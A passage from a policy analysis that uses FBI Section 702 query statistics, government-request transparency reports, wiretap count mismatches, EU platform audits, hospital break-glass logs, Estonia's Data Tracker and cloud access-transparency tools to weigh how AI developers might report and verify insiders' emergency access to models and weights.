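The DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not try to measure the effect of each reform, because the FBI had introduced so many within a few years. It credited oversight in general with exposing the problems and helping to correct them, but did not single out the public statistics.

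### Searches that staff may have stopped making

Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses worried that the number had fallen too far, because the FBI might miss a threat if staff had stopped running searches they should run. The witnesses offered three explanations. Staff had to write a justification and fill in a long form for each search. They had to answer auditors' questions weeks or months later, which some witnesses called "audit fatigue". They also feared punishment for honest mistakes, and some called suspension "FISA jail", after the initials of the surveillance act. Many searches find nothing, so an agent may decide that a search is not worth the trouble.

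The evidence for this is weak. Nobody has analysed the causes of the decline, and the witnesses relied mainly on anecdotes. None of the employees who told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General about their own searches said they were reluctant, although several had heard that colleagues were. At least one mid-sized field office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 searches since June 2023, including searches for foreigners. Its lawyers coped with the work, and its agents welcomed having their reasons on file to protect them. Employees may also overestimate the risk of discipline, given that the FBI found negligence in fewer than 1 per cent of the cases it assessed.

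ODNI attributes the low totals since RISAA largely to stricter technical and policy controls and to "individual caution" among staff adapting to the new rules. The FBI and the Justice Department have told employees to keep making searches that meet the standard.

The total cannot show whether agents are avoiding improper searches or searches they should have run, because either lowers the count. An AI developer would have the same problem with its emergency sessions. If staff used break-glass access half as often after the company began publishing the figure, they might have stopped abusing it, or they might be leaving faults unrepaired overnight to avoid an awkward review.

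### The filter that left no record

The FBI's main system for searching Section 702 material, which the DOJ Office of the Inspector General calls System 1, has an "advanced filter function". An employee could choose a target's phone number or email address, see a list of the people who had been in contact with it, and pick one to read that person's messages. An agent reading the Beirut arms dealer's emails could pick the Ohio accountant from the list without typing her name into a search box.

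The FBI did not treat the agent's use of the filter as a query, so System 1 did not require him to give a reason or get a lawyer's approval, and did not record the use. That use was missing from the published total and from the audit that RISAA requires of every search for an American.

Lawyers at the National Security Division discovered the problem in about August 2024 and promptly told the surveillance court. They have no access to System 1 themselves, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it during office visits and training, and have occasionally spotted functions that led to violations. After watching the filter in use and consulting ODNI and the FBI's technical and legal staff, they concluded that each use was a query. They updated the court in December 2024 and gave it their final findings in early 2025. At about that time, the FBI switched the filter off on the lawyers' instructions.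 Later in 2025 the FBI brought it back in a form that records each use as a query and asks for the same information as any other search.

Staff could therefore keep using the filter for several months after the lawyers found it. Just Security calls the delay inexplicable and adds that nobody has said how long the filter had been in use before August 2024.

The government's defence is that the filter only narrowed the results of an earlier search, so if that search was lawful, most uses of the filter probably met the legal standard too. The Justice Department's lawyers found no sign that anyone had used it to search for politicians or journalists, or purely for evidence of a crime. But they had no historical records to check, so they could say only that "most, but not necessarily all" uses met the standard. They accepted that some were probably searches for Americans that lacked the required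 approval and written reason.

Just Security correctly concludes that the true number of searches in 2024 and 2025 is unknown, as is the share that complied with the rules. Uses of the filter went unrecorded from August 2024 or earlier until early 2025, so the gap covers at least the last few months of the 2024 reporting year and the first few months of the 2025 reporting year.

The missing searches could account for the whole fall in the count between 2023 and 2024. Between 1,500 and 2,500 people searched Section 702 material in the year from April 2024. To bring the 2024 total up to the previous year's 57,094, they would have had to search for about 51,600 new terms through the filter, or between 21 and 34 each. That is about one every couple of weeks if the filter was available all year. There is no evidence that this happened, and if the filter was already in use in 2023, that year's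 total is too low as well. But the published figures are not enough to rule it out. The fall between 2021 and 2022 is much more certain, because more than 2.8 million missing terms would be needed to cancel it.

The repair also makes the latest figures harder to compare. The 2025 total should include uses of the restored filter, which the 2024 total left out, so some of the rise from 5,518 to 7,413 may come from counting searches that staff were already making. Another part may come from criminal cases in which prosecutors had to look for evidence to disclose to the defence. Such searches rose from 113 to 1,081, which could explain up to half of the increase. ODNI mentions the criminal cases, but its chapter on Section 702 gives both totals without mentioning the filter.

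### Who could check the count

Even the Justice Department's lawyers could not have found the missing searches by auditing the recorded ones. Every week the FBI sends logs of its searches to the department's National Security Division. The division's lawyers reviewed all 9,089 that the FBI had labelled as searches for Americans in the year from 20 April 2024, a figure that is higher than the published total partly because it includes repeats. They found 127 that broke the rules, of which 68 failed the legal standard, mostly because of typing errors or a forgotten limit on the search. Only 18 lacked enough facts to justify them. The check was thorough, but the resulting compliance rate of 98.6 per cent applies only to recorded searches. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General relied on the lawyers' judgments and did not examine individual searches.

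An append-only log would not have helped, because there were no entries to protect. People exposed the filter by watching the software in use and asking what each function did.

Mislabelling also leaves searches out of the published count. In 2021 the department's lawyers found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches, over 90 per cent of which were searches for Americans labelled as foreign. That is at least 54,000 searches, almost ten times the total published for 2024. Under the newer rules, the lawyers sampled about 11,000 searches labelled foreign and found 66 such errors (0.6 per cent), 37 of them made by one employee working from outdated guidance. If that rate held for all searches labelled foreign, every 100,000 would include about 600 searches for Americans. ODNI's chapter does not give the number of foreign searches, so readers cannot work out how many searches for Americans are missing.

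People outside the government have even less information. Withholding some details, such as the names that agents searched for, protects the people concerned and the investigations. It is less clear whom the government protects by omitting a note about the filter, since the DOJ Office of the Inspector General had already described the filter publicly in October 2025. The companies that hand over the messages publish totals of the orders they receive, but outsiders cannot use these totals to confirm how often the FBI later searches the messages it has stored.

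The FBI also has its own audit office, which Attorney General William Barr authorised in 2020 after a series of violations. The office built a dashboard that lets lawyers and managers follow searches in nearly real time, and since April 2024 it has audited every recorded search for an American in parallel with the Justice Department. Its national security unit had only three employees and three contractors. More than a dozen posts were empty, and a government hiring freeze blocked the candidates it had lined up. The office also received no logs from a second, less-used search system until March 2025.

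That same month, its staff learned that the office would become part of the FBI's Inspection Division and lose its assistant director. The assistant director resigned in April 2025, and an acting section chief took over. The FBI said the reorganisation was awaiting the Justice Department's approval. Staff said their mission had not changed, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General thought it too early to judge the effect. The contract that supplies half of the unit's workforce also ends in 2026.

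None of this would show in the yearly total. If weaker auditing led staff to label more searches wrongly, the total would fall, and the FBI would appear to be making progress. For this reason, the inspectors recommended that the Justice Department's lawyers, who do not work for the FBI, keep reviewing every search for an American after the legal requirement to do so ended in April 2026. The FBI said it would continue to work with them on this.

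**Refused requests.** The FBI records the sensitive searches that its deputy director approves but not those he rejects. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, said that he had refused several, some because of how they would look and others because the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way. The FBI could not confirm this from its records. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended that it keep a list of refusals, and suggested that a spreadsheet would do. The FBI also rejected this recommendation, replying that the list would take extra resources without giving Americans any more privacy. But without a count of refusals, the public cannot tell whether an official weighs each request or signs them all. A developer that reported its overrides would face the same problem unless it also reported how many requests its managers had turned down.

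### What Congress did with the number

The published total has had its clearest effect outside the FBI. When Congress debated Section 702 in 2024, everyone could see from it that the FBI had searched for Americans on a very large scale. Members also knew the FBI had searched for protesters, donors and their own colleagues, which probably angered them more than any total. A proposal to require a court order before the FBI could search the contents of Americans' messages failed in the House by a single vote.

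RISAA, the law that Congress passed instead, renewed Section 702 for two years and wrote many of the FBI's existing reforms into statute, so the FBI could no longer drop them quietly. It also ended the FBI's exemption from reporting and required more detailed public figures. In the first of these, for 2025, 3,934 search terms concerned a target or subject of an FBI investigation, and staff used another 786 mainly to protect the person they searched for, such as a possible victim of hacking. That leaves roughly 2,700 terms in neither group. Part of the gap arises because the FBI began recording the categories a month into the reporting year and left out tests and uncertain cases. A member of Congress could reasonably ask about the rest, which a single total would not have revealed.

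Both sides of the warrant debate now rely on the figures. Opponents of a warrant requirement cite the fall to 5,518 as proof that the 2024 reforms work. Just Security replies that a smaller number makes warrants more practical. When the FBI ran more than 200,000 searches a year, the government argued that warrants would overwhelm the courts, an objection that is much weaker at a few thousand. Most proposals would also let the FBI check first whether the American had been in contact with a target, which by the government's own statistics would remove between 62 and 98 per cent of the applications. On the 2025 total, that would leave between 150 and 2,800 a year. Nobody outside the government could have made this estimate without a published count, and even a count that misses some searches is good enough for it.

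The count is a poor guide to whether the FBI now obeys the rules, but it was used as one again when Section 702 was due for renewal in April 2026. Before the vote, a Justice Department official gave the total for 2025 in a letter. Just Security urged Congress to find out, before relying on the count, whether it also missed searches made with other tools, at the FBI or elsewhere. The latest total had risen by 34 per cent. Just Security called it "significantly higher" than the previous one, while ODNI wrote that the number had "slightly increased".

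## Company reports on secret government orders

When the government demands a customer's data from a phone or internet company, the company can also count the demand. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) traces the practice of publishing these counts to Google, which issued its first report on governments' data requests in 2010. According to *Mixed traditions* (Ballard and Parsons, 2022), two technology companies had such a report in 2012, and 71 had one in 2020.

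Most of the growth came after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents naming companies that had helped with American surveillance. New America's *A Spotlight on Transparency* describes a crisis of confidence among customers, which was followed by many companies pressing for the right to publish how many secret orders they received. The government treated these totals as classified, and in August 2013 it moved to stop Google and Microsoft from publishing theirs, the campaign group Access Now reported. Early in 2014 it let five companies publish totals in broad ranges. Congress wrote a version of that compromise into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, and almost all the major online services then began to report.

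### Ranges that start at zero

In a national security letter, the FBI demands a company's records about a customer, such as billing details, but not the contents of messages. Orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which contains Section 702, can compel the contents as well. Companies usually have to keep these letters and orders secret, but the US Code's *Public reporting by persons subject to orders* (2019) gives them four ways to publish totals.

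| Frequency | What the company counts | Width of range | Lowest range | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Letters, orders for contents and other orders separately, with some detail on the legal power used | 1,000 | 0–999 | None for letters, at least 180 days for orders |
| Every six months | The same three groups, without that detail | 500 | 0–499 | None for letters, at least 180 days for orders |
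| Every six months | Everything combined | 250 | 0–249 | None |
| Every year | Everything combined | 100 | 0–99 | At least a year |

A company can also publish the number of accounts targeted, in the same ranges. The lowest range always includes zero, so a company that has received some secret orders but no national security letters cannot say that it received no letters.

If a company chose to report the combined half-yearly total, and its orders rose from 10 to 200 between one half-year and the next, it would print "0–249" both times. If they rose from 249 to 250, the range would change to "250–499", and a reader might think that surveillance had doubled. Yearly ranges of 100 would show the rise from 10 to 200, but only a year or more after it happened, and a rise from 10 to 90 would still not show.

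Ranges obscure large numbers much less than small ones. If the government had targeted 40,000 accounts at one company, a range of 1,000 would still give readers the figure to within 2.5 per cent.

### Twitter v. Garland

Twitter wanted to publish more than the ranges allowed. In April 2014 it sent the FBI a two-page draft report on the second half of 2013, with the exact numbers of letters and orders, including zeros. The draft also gave ranges of 100 for each type and 25 for the combined total, both starting at 1 so that zero would be reported separately. The FBI replied that the numbers were classified. It would let Twitter say that surveillance affected only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of its users, a claim readers could not check.

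Twitter sued, arguing that the ban violated its right to free speech on a matter of public concern, and that the FBI had to assess the harm from this particular report before suppressing it. It also argued that a government that blocks publication in advance must go to court promptly and prove its case.

Jay Tabb, who ran the FBI's National Security Branch, answered that the figures would give terrorists and other adversaries a "roadmap". He said a rise over time would reveal that the FBI was concentrating on Twitter, separate figures for orders seeking the contents of communications would reveal what kind of data it collected, and a zero would reveal a safe channel. Other companies would then demand the right to publish their own figures, he argued, and adversaries could compare services and choose the least watched.

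In *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), three Ninth Circuit judges ruled for the government. They applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction on speech is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Judge Daniel Bress wrote that invoking national security does not defeat every free-speech challenge (Fortune, 2023), but the judges had read classified FBI declarations and found them persuasive. They also held that the timetable courts impose on film censors does not apply to information that a company learns only through the government's confidential demands. EFF, a digital-rights group, called the ruling disappointing and dangerous.

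The FBI's reasoning is strongest when a small service would report zero orders, since a spy who learns that nobody is watching an app can move to it. It is weaker for old totals at a large platform, where a careful spy would already expect surveillance. Twitter's figures were more than nine years old when the court ruled. Neither Twitter nor the public could tell whether the classified evidence justified keeping them secret for so long. Twitter's lawyer had passed the background check for a security clearance, but the government refused to show him the evidence because representing a private company gave him no official "need to know". The judges could see the hidden material, as could the auditors Forethought proposes for checking redactions, but they heard only the government's arguments about it.

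Some companies try to report a count of zero with a warrant canary, a regular statement that they have never received a particular kind of secret order. They stop making the statement once they receive one. The reporting limits apply only to companies "subject to a nondisclosure requirement", so a company that has received nothing remains free to say so. A canary can reveal only the first order, and readers may take an accidental omission as a sign of a secret order. The law on reporting does not settle whether the government could force a company to keep repeating a statement that had become false.

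An AI developer could adapt the idea by having its head of security sign a statement each quarter that no executive had used an unrestricted model without a second person's approval. If that were untrue, the head of security could decline to sign, which takes less courage than accusing the chief executive.

### Emergency access in ranges

No law requires AI developers to make their access statistics less precise, but a developer might choose to do so and claim that security required it. Two Canadian telecoms companies, Shaw and Videotron, reported government requests in ranges of 0–100 and justified this by citing official guidelines, although the guidelines were optional and the companies otherwise followed them only in part. Ballard and Parsons conclude that such a range gives only "the illusion of transparency", because readers cannot tell whether the company received any requests at all.

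Break-glass events are few, so reporting them in ranges would hide most of what readers could learn from them. The fictional developer in the specimen report had 121 emergency sessions in half a year, which it would report as "0–249" if it used ranges of 250. If staff used the procedure twice as often, it would still report the 242 sessions as "0–249". Executive overrides rose from none to three, but even the narrowest statutory ranges would show "0–99" in both quarters.

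Reporting in ranges would do the most harm to the count of sessions that nobody reviewed. That count should always be zero, so a range that includes both zero and one would make it useless.

Part of Tabb's argument applies to AI developers, because a thief could compare their figures and attack the developer with the most late reviews. But a developer can remove that weakness by reviewing sessions on time, whereas the FBI cannot watch every platform equally closely. If a developer still insisted on publishing ranges, it could report zero separately and start the lowest range at 1, as Twitter proposed. Readers would then see the first override by an executive and the first unreviewed session.

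### Two counts of the same wiretaps

The courts and the phone companies each publish exact totals for wiretaps in ordinary criminal cases. Judges and prosecutors must report every wiretap to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which publishes a yearly Wiretap Report, and the phone companies count the wiretaps they carry out. In 2015 Albert Gidari, a privacy lawyer, compared the two totals in *Wiretap Numbers Don't Add Up*, published in Just Security. His follow-up, *Wiretap Numbers Still Don't Add Up* (Gidari 2016), found that the gap between them had grown.

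| Year | Wiretaps authorised, according to the courts | Wiretaps reported by AT&T, Sprint, T-Mobile and Verizon | Companies' total divided by courts' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3,554 | 10,712 | 3.0 |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 11,633 | 2.8 |

The true gap was larger, because other companies received orders too. Google and Facebook, for example, reported 311 between them for 2015.

Gidari tested the likely explanations for the 2014 gap between the companies' and courts' figures in Just Security's *The Government’s Wiretap Orders Still Don’t Add Up*. A wiretap order lasts up to 30 days, and a judge can extend it. If the companies counted each extension as a new order, the 1,532 extensions would bring the courts' figure for wiretaps actually installed from 3,514 to 5,046, still less than half of the companies' total. Orders that began in one year and ended in the next should roughly cancel out.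 Orders sent to several companies probably don't explain the gap either, because 96 per cent of the wiretaps were on mobile phones, and only one company serves each phone.

An order can also cover several phones, which the companies may count separately. Gidari accepted that this could explain some of the gap, but noted that the courts listed only 3,552 devices or locations. That is almost the same as the number of orders, which suggests that the Administrative Office classifies each order by type of location and does not count the phones. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* supports this reading, since it lists 1,633 of that year's 1,735 wiretaps as having no specified location. If the companies counted every phone and every extension, an average of just over two phones per order would explain the whole gap. That is plausible in drug cases, which make up most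 of the total, but nobody has confirmed it. A year after his first article, Gidari said in an interview reproduced in Stanford CIS's *US wiretap figures don't match what the phone giants are saying* that no one seemed to have an adequate explanation.

Some officials also fail to report. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts had no matching data from a prosecutor for 1,081, or 30 per cent, of the wiretaps that judges authorised in 2014, and for 19 per cent in 2025. These wiretaps are still in the total because the judges reported them, but one that neither the judge nor the prosecutor reported would be missing. The office now also leaves out any report that fails its quality checks, without saying how many it rejects. Its *Wiretap Report 2024* attributes a 95 per cent fall in the average cost of a wiretap to the previous year's figure of $4.5 billion for wiretaps in Suffolk, New York,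 which suggests that the checks miss some errors.

A state prosecutor forged a judge's signature and wiretapped her boyfriend, a detective, for a year. Gidari presumes that the phone company counted the forged order and that the courts did not. If so, the company's independent count included an insider's abuse that the official count missed. But no reader could have found one forged order in a gap of almost 7,500 between the companies' and the courts' counts. Someone would have had to match the two sets of orders one by one.

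### A second counter for an AI developer

Comparing two counts of the same events can reveal a discrepancy that a single total would hide. If a developer reports 63 break-glass sessions and an outside company has recorded 64, the counts differ by one, no matter how many sessions ordinary faults caused that quarter. This works only if both count the same thing over the same period, which the phone companies and the courts apparently did not do.

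A cloud company that rents computers to the developer is probably the best candidate. It keeps its own records because it charges for storage and for data that leaves its machines, and the developer's administrators cannot edit its internal records. A phone company similarly knows about a wiretap because it has to carry it out. However, the cloud company cannot distinguish emergency sessions from ordinary ones unless the developer tells it which accounts are for emergencies, and it may miss what an engineer does inside a rented machine. Some cloud companies have also invested in the developers they serve, and a developer that runs its own data centres has no such company.

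A security vendor could count something narrower. If it ran the vault that holds the emergency passwords, it could compare its own count of withdrawals with the sessions in the developer's log. This check would miss an insider who obtained the password some other way. The vendor also depends on the developer for business.

An independent evaluator such as METR is less suited to counting, because it normally sees only what the developer shows it. It could instead compare the two lists and investigate any session that appeared on only one. Hosts and vendors do not usually publish details about their clients, so the developer would have to agree to the comparison in its contracts. If the developer later withdrew that agreement, outsiders who knew about it could ask why.

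### Whether reports changed anyone's conduct

*The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports* (Parsons, 2017) found that telecoms companies' reports had changed the companies' own behaviour and drawn the interest of outsiders, but had largely failed to make governments more accountable. At an AI developer, security staff would compile the figures, as the telecoms companies did, and executives, like the government officials, would be among the people whose power the figures measured. If the parallel holds, publication would improve the reports sooner than it restrained the executives.

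Parsons also found that Canadian companies routinely left out informal help with surveillance that no law required, because they counted only formal demands. A developer could make the same omission by reporting emergency sessions but not the permanent access that some executives hold, since those executives never need to open an emergency session.

Ballard and Parsons later compared the reports of 13 telecoms companies in Canada, Britain and the United States. Outside pressure had improved some of the reports. After sharp criticism, for example, Verizon committed to telling customers about requests for their data where the law allowed. Other companies lost interest. BT left four years between reports, and Vodafone had published no statement on law enforcement since 2015. Ballard and Parsons did not test whether better reports led to more accountable conduct, which they called perhaps the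 most significant question for later research.

The pressure to publish seems to come more from campaigners and researchers than from customers. Gidari does not expect customers to choose a provider by its number of wiretaps. Companies still gain from publishing. Furl's *Transparency reports as CSR reports* summarises research which found that the reports generally give technology companies legitimacy, although nobody regulates the reports.

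### Audited reports in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act specifies what the largest online platforms must report and requires them to hire and pay an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply with the Act. Zornetta studied the first audits of 19 platforms and search engines and found "significant discrepancies" in how they carried out their transparency duties. She concludes that a legal duty to publish does not make figures reliable unless someone can verify them.

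Outsiders found some of the problems with simple arithmetic. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, added up the categories in Instagram's reports and compared the sums with the published totals. The first report gave a total of 76.3 million removals, but its categories came to only 4.9 million, leaving 94 per cent without a category. Much of the gap may have been spam, which is not listed in the first report but accounts for 29.6 million removals in the second. The gap shrank to about 1.25 million in the third report and to under 150,000 in the fourth.

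The researchers also compared Instagram's reports with an EU database in which platforms must record the reason for each moderation decision, and found major discrepancies. Instagram's owner, Meta, supplies both sets of figures, so agreement between them would have proved little. But anyone can compare the two, and keeping two sets of false figures consistent is harder than inventing one.

The audits have become more favourable. According to Compact (2026), a Dutch trade magazine, every first-round audit report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. KPMG (2026), one of the auditors, calculates that the share of positive opinions rose from 72 to 79 per cent in the second round, while the share of negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. Google reports that its auditor, EY, found that its services complied with 331 of 352 obligations. These figures cover all the duties in the act,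 so they do not measure the accuracy of the published statistics.

Better compliance may explain the improvement, but platforms also influence how strictly auditors judge them. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that platforms had defined compliance benchmarks themselves. They also choose their auditors. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its peers, including on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. X then replaced it with BDO, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The act limits how long an auditor may work for the same platform, but it did not prevent this change. An AI developer could also replace a critical auditor of its access statistics unless a regulator, or at least the board, controlled the appointment.

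## Access records shown to patients, citizens and cloud customers

Some systems disclose each instance of insider access, but only to the person whose data the insider opened. A patient might learn, for example, that a particular nurse read her file on Tuesday. The patient knows whether that nurse was treating her, which a reader could not tell from a published total.

### Emergency access in hospitals

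A hospital's record system normally lets staff open only the files their job requires. A nurse can read the files of patients on her own ward but not those of patients upstairs. These rules don't cover every emergency, such as a man who collapses in the car park and belongs to no ward, so the doctor who reaches him can override them, which is known as "breaking the glass". According to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a design for a medical card that patients would carry, the doctor must give a reason, in addition to the usual logging and review.

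*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital system that relied heavily on such exceptions. It concluded that staff used them too often, and in too many parts of the hospital, for them to count as exceptions. A later review of ways to monitor hospital staff, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, gives figures for a Norwegian study that is probably the same one. In that study, 12,298 employees, about 45 per cent of the system's users, had authorised themselves to open roughly half of 100,000 patient records.

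Most of the staff who used emergency access were presumably doing their jobs. A physiotherapist who works on six wards will need it all day if the rules assign her to only one. As in the specimen report, the count would therefore be almost useless for finding one snooper, but it can still show whether the rules fit the work. If staff need emergency access to open half of all records, the hospital has misjudged who needs to see what.

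Routine exceptions also overwhelm the reviewers. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian thesis, simulated a hospital that grants access by job role, and found that nobody could feasibly audit all the exceptions at a large hospital. Even checking a few per cent would be a very large job. At five minutes each, for instance, reviewing 50,000 records would take one person about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of work. According to the thesis, basing access on decisions about each patient's care would probably lead to fewer exceptions and save staff the time they spend unlocking files. These results come from a simulation, but they agree with what Rostad and Edsberg saw in real logs.

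A hospital can do better by comparing the log with another record. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* describes a monitoring system at a large academic medical centre that flagged medical staff who opened the file of a patient they were not treating and had no permission to see. The system flagged 444 employees in the first seven months of 2018. It could do this only because it had information about who was treating whom.

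An AI developer whose approval rules fit the work badly could end up in the same position. If engineers used break-glass access 6,000 times a quarter, instead of the specimen developer's 63, reviewers could check only a sample. The published figure would also be more informative alongside the number of ordinary privileged sessions. Sixty-three emergencies would be exceptional if there were 5,000 ordinary sessions, but if there were only 90, emergency access would have become routine.

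### Estonia's Data Tracker

Estonia lets people see part of the access log for their own government records. Its Data Tracker has been running since 2017, according to e-Estonia, the country's showcase for its digital services. Anyone with an electronic identity can log in to the state portal and see who looked up their personal data, when and why.

Estonia stores personal data in many separate registers, which exchange information over a system called X-Road. The Information System Authority's *Data tracker* explains that the authority supplies a common protocol and that each register's owner must build its own connection. The authority also offers an application that lets a register's internal auditors monitor their colleagues' searches.

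An unfamiliar name in the list often has an innocent explanation, such as a locum covering for the family doctor. A patient who is unsure can ask the clinic, which must answer within a month. If the answer does not satisfy her, she can complain to the Data Protection Inspectorate, which can investigate.

In Plantera's *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*, Maarja Kirss of the Inspectorate calls the tracker a "preventive mechanism". The article's standard example of misuse is a doctor who looks up a neighbour. Fines for looking at data without good reason are typically no more than €100, although the law allows up to €1,600. Plantera argues that the size of the fine deters officials less than knowing that the person whose data they view can see that they looked. This is plausible, but neither he nor Kirss gives figures for misuse before and after the tracker began.

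Over four days in June 2024, someone ran more than 100,000 searches of the electronic land register by personal identity code. The searches left entries in the Data Trackers of the people he looked up, and several of them noticed the entries and contacted the Inspectorate, which opened proceedings. According to the reprimand that ended the case, Andmekaitse Inspektsioon's *Noomitus ja menetluse lõpetamise teade isikuandmete kaitse asjas* (2024), he was a private person who had written a program to download the data automatically. He had taken the identity codes from the business register and had no connection with most of the people.

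Estonia's land register is open to everyone, so each search on its own would probably have been lawful. The Inspectorate normally treats a private person's single search as a personal matter outside data protection law, but it decided that a server program searching at this scale was not covered by that exception and had no legal basis. The man deleted the data and received a reprimand. The case shows that strangers acted separately on entries they could not explain. It does not prove that the tracker restrains officials, because the man was not an official.

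A larger affair involving officials came to light another way. Baltic News' *Justice chancellor* reports that state agencies had made tens of thousands of inquiries about people's bank accounts in a year through the enforcement register. The Chancellor of Justice, Ülle Madise, who reviews whether the state respects the constitution and people's rights, investigated concerns that the agencies had done this without the account holders' knowledge. She found that they had no proper legal basis for the inquiries. According to Via Baltica's *Estonia*, the Financial Intelligence Unit, which looks for money laundering, had checked about 2,000 full bank statements when the law allowed it only basic account details. The unit then suspended the practice.

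The unit's officers may well have believed they were entitled to the statements. An account holder who saw such an entry might have been puzzled, but she would have needed to know the law to recognise a violation. Affected people are much better at spotting access that makes no sense in their own lives than access that is routine but illegal.

Citizens who read a list of searches also cannot see misconduct that involves no search. In its 2025 yearbook, Andmekaitse Inspektsioon reports that the police had kept case data past the legal deadlines for archiving or deleting it, and had built a data warehouse that no regulation mentioned. The Inspectorate found both problems by examining the police database itself.

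The tracker leaves out most private companies, and it can show searches of a register only if the register's owner has built the connection. The owner therefore supplies the evidence against its own staff. A citizen can challenge an unexpected entry, but an empty list may mean either that nobody looked or that the register did not report a search.

### What cloud companies show their customers

Businesses that rent computers and storage from a cloud company worry about its employees much as patients worry about hospital staff. Google Cloud offers its customers a product called Access Transparency. According to Google Cloud, the product's logs record what Google's staff do with a customer's data, whereas ordinary audit logs record what the customer's own staff do. Customers who want more control can use a related product, Access Approval, to decide on each request before anyone at Google can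 access their data.

Customers can usually tell whether a log entry makes sense by comparing it with their support tickets. According to eWeek's *New 'Transparency' Logs Tell Customers When Google Accesses Cloud Data*, Google's staff typically access a customer's systems because the customer has called for support and Google has opened a ticket. A customer therefore has reason to question an entry with no matching ticket, and to doubt the log if it has no entry for a ticket that Google could only have solved by reading the database. However, the tickets only record access the customer requested.

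Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists what the logs omit. The most important omission is access that the law forbids Google to disclose. For this, Google refers customers to its transparency report, so a customer who might be the target of a secret order sees only the kind of total that the phone companies publish. Google also leaves out access by its standard automated systems, on the grounds that several people have reviewed the code for security and privacy. Other omissions are less worrying. For example, if a customer has given Google's staff permission through its own settings, the ordinary audit logs record what the staff do, provided the customer has switched those logs on.

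Access records are less complete for Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, where staff access to customers' data "isn't always logged", according to Google Cloud's *Supported services*.

Microsoft uses a service called Customer Lockbox to ask for cloud customers' permission before a support engineer sees their data. Suppose a company's database fails and its staff open a support ticket. If the Microsoft engineer cannot fix the fault with standard tools, he requests extra permissions from a system that checks his identity and the scope of the request, and may also require a manager's approval. If he needs to see the company's data, Customer Lockbox emails someone the company has authorised, who reads the details and approves or refuses. An approval lasts for a set time. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.

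A customer who ignores a Lockbox email is still protected, whereas an Estonian who never logs in will not find out that a doctor opened his file. Lockbox also does not rely on deterrence, because a customer's refusal blocks the access. But the customer has to switch Lockbox on, and it does not cover everything.

Microsoft sends no Lockbox request for what it calls "break glass" events, such as a major outage or a security incident. It also sends none if an engineer sees customer data by accident, for instance while capturing network traffic to trace a fault, or if a government demands the data. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst, lists the same three gaps. Microsoft says that emergencies are rare and mostly do not require customer data. A customer cannot confirm this because its Lockbox records omit these emergencies. A published total would tell customers how often staff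 bypassed Lockbox.

Microsoft's assurance for these hidden cases is an outside audit of its controls, called a SOC 2 audit. The report for the year to September 2024 carries Deloitte & Touche's name. Customers may share the report only with users of their own services built on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and must keep a list of everyone who receives it, so journalists and other outsiders normally cannot read it. An audit of controls also tests whether procedures worked over a period, usually from samples, and does not recount every access.

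### Readers who know what to expect

These systems work best when the recipient of a record knows what access to expect and has a reason to care. The land register victims met both conditions, as does a company whose database a stranger opens without a ticket. Each recipient also has little to read. A list of 50,000 exceptions would overwhelm a hospital's auditors, but divided among the patients it might come to one or two entries each.

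Most people will not read their access records, but the records can still expose repeated abuse. Suppose one patient in twenty reads her log and would recognise an improper entry. A doctor who looks up a single neighbour has a 5 per cent chance of being caught. If he looks up fifty people, and they decide independently whether to check, the chance that at least one of them catches him is about 92 per cent. A published total would be much less likely to expose him.

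The estimate is too optimistic for patients who cannot judge the entries and need someone else to check for them. Someone who spent two weeks in intensive care will not know most of the forty names in her log, and a man with dementia may never read his.

### Whom to notify about a model

AI developers could copy these arrangements most directly for customers' conversations. A law firm shown that an employee had read its exchanges with a model would know whether it had asked for help. Microsoft's Lockbox already covers the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, so some business customers have this protection against Microsoft's engineers.

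A developer that notified customers when staff accessed their data would need exceptions, because a notice would warn a customer suspected of planning a cyberattack. The company could delay the notice until the investigation ended, and publish how many notices it was holding back and for how long. If staff routinely read samples of free chatbot conversations to check quality, and users got a notice for each one, they would soon stop reading the notices.

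Developers should not decide alone whether an incident is serious enough to mention. In February 2024, hackers stole data on more than 750,000 people from the loyalty scheme of an Estonian pharmacy chain. Andmekaitse Inspektsioon, Estonia's data protection inspectorate, reports that the company told the authorities but decided not to tell the customers, because it wrongly believed that the data did not reveal purchases of medicines. Plantera, by contrast, writes that the company moved quickly to inform them. The inspectorate ordered the company to tell the customers and later fined it €3 million, which the company is contesting in court. The investigation also found that several people had shared one administrator's name and password, and when an account is shared, an affected person cannot learn who was behind an entry even from an accurate log.

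It is harder to show access records to the people affected when an insider steals or misuses the model itself. An engineer who copies the weights opens nobody's file, and no log can list in advance the strangers a thief could attack months later. An employee who uses a helpful-only model to break into a neighbour's email does have a victim, but the log contains the neighbour's name only if the employee typed it.

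Theft of weights by a cloud company's employee is an exception, because the developer is then the customer. A developer that stores weights on rented machines can turn on Access Transparency or Lockbox and receive notices of access by the host's staff, with the gaps already described. For access by its own staff, the developer has to appoint someone to act as the affected person.

The team that trained the model is a strong candidate to be shown the access records. Its members know whether anyone planned to copy the weights on a Sunday night, and they have a reason to protect several months of their own work. But they are unlikely to challenge a vice-president who claims that the copy is for a confidential project, and some of them may be his friends.

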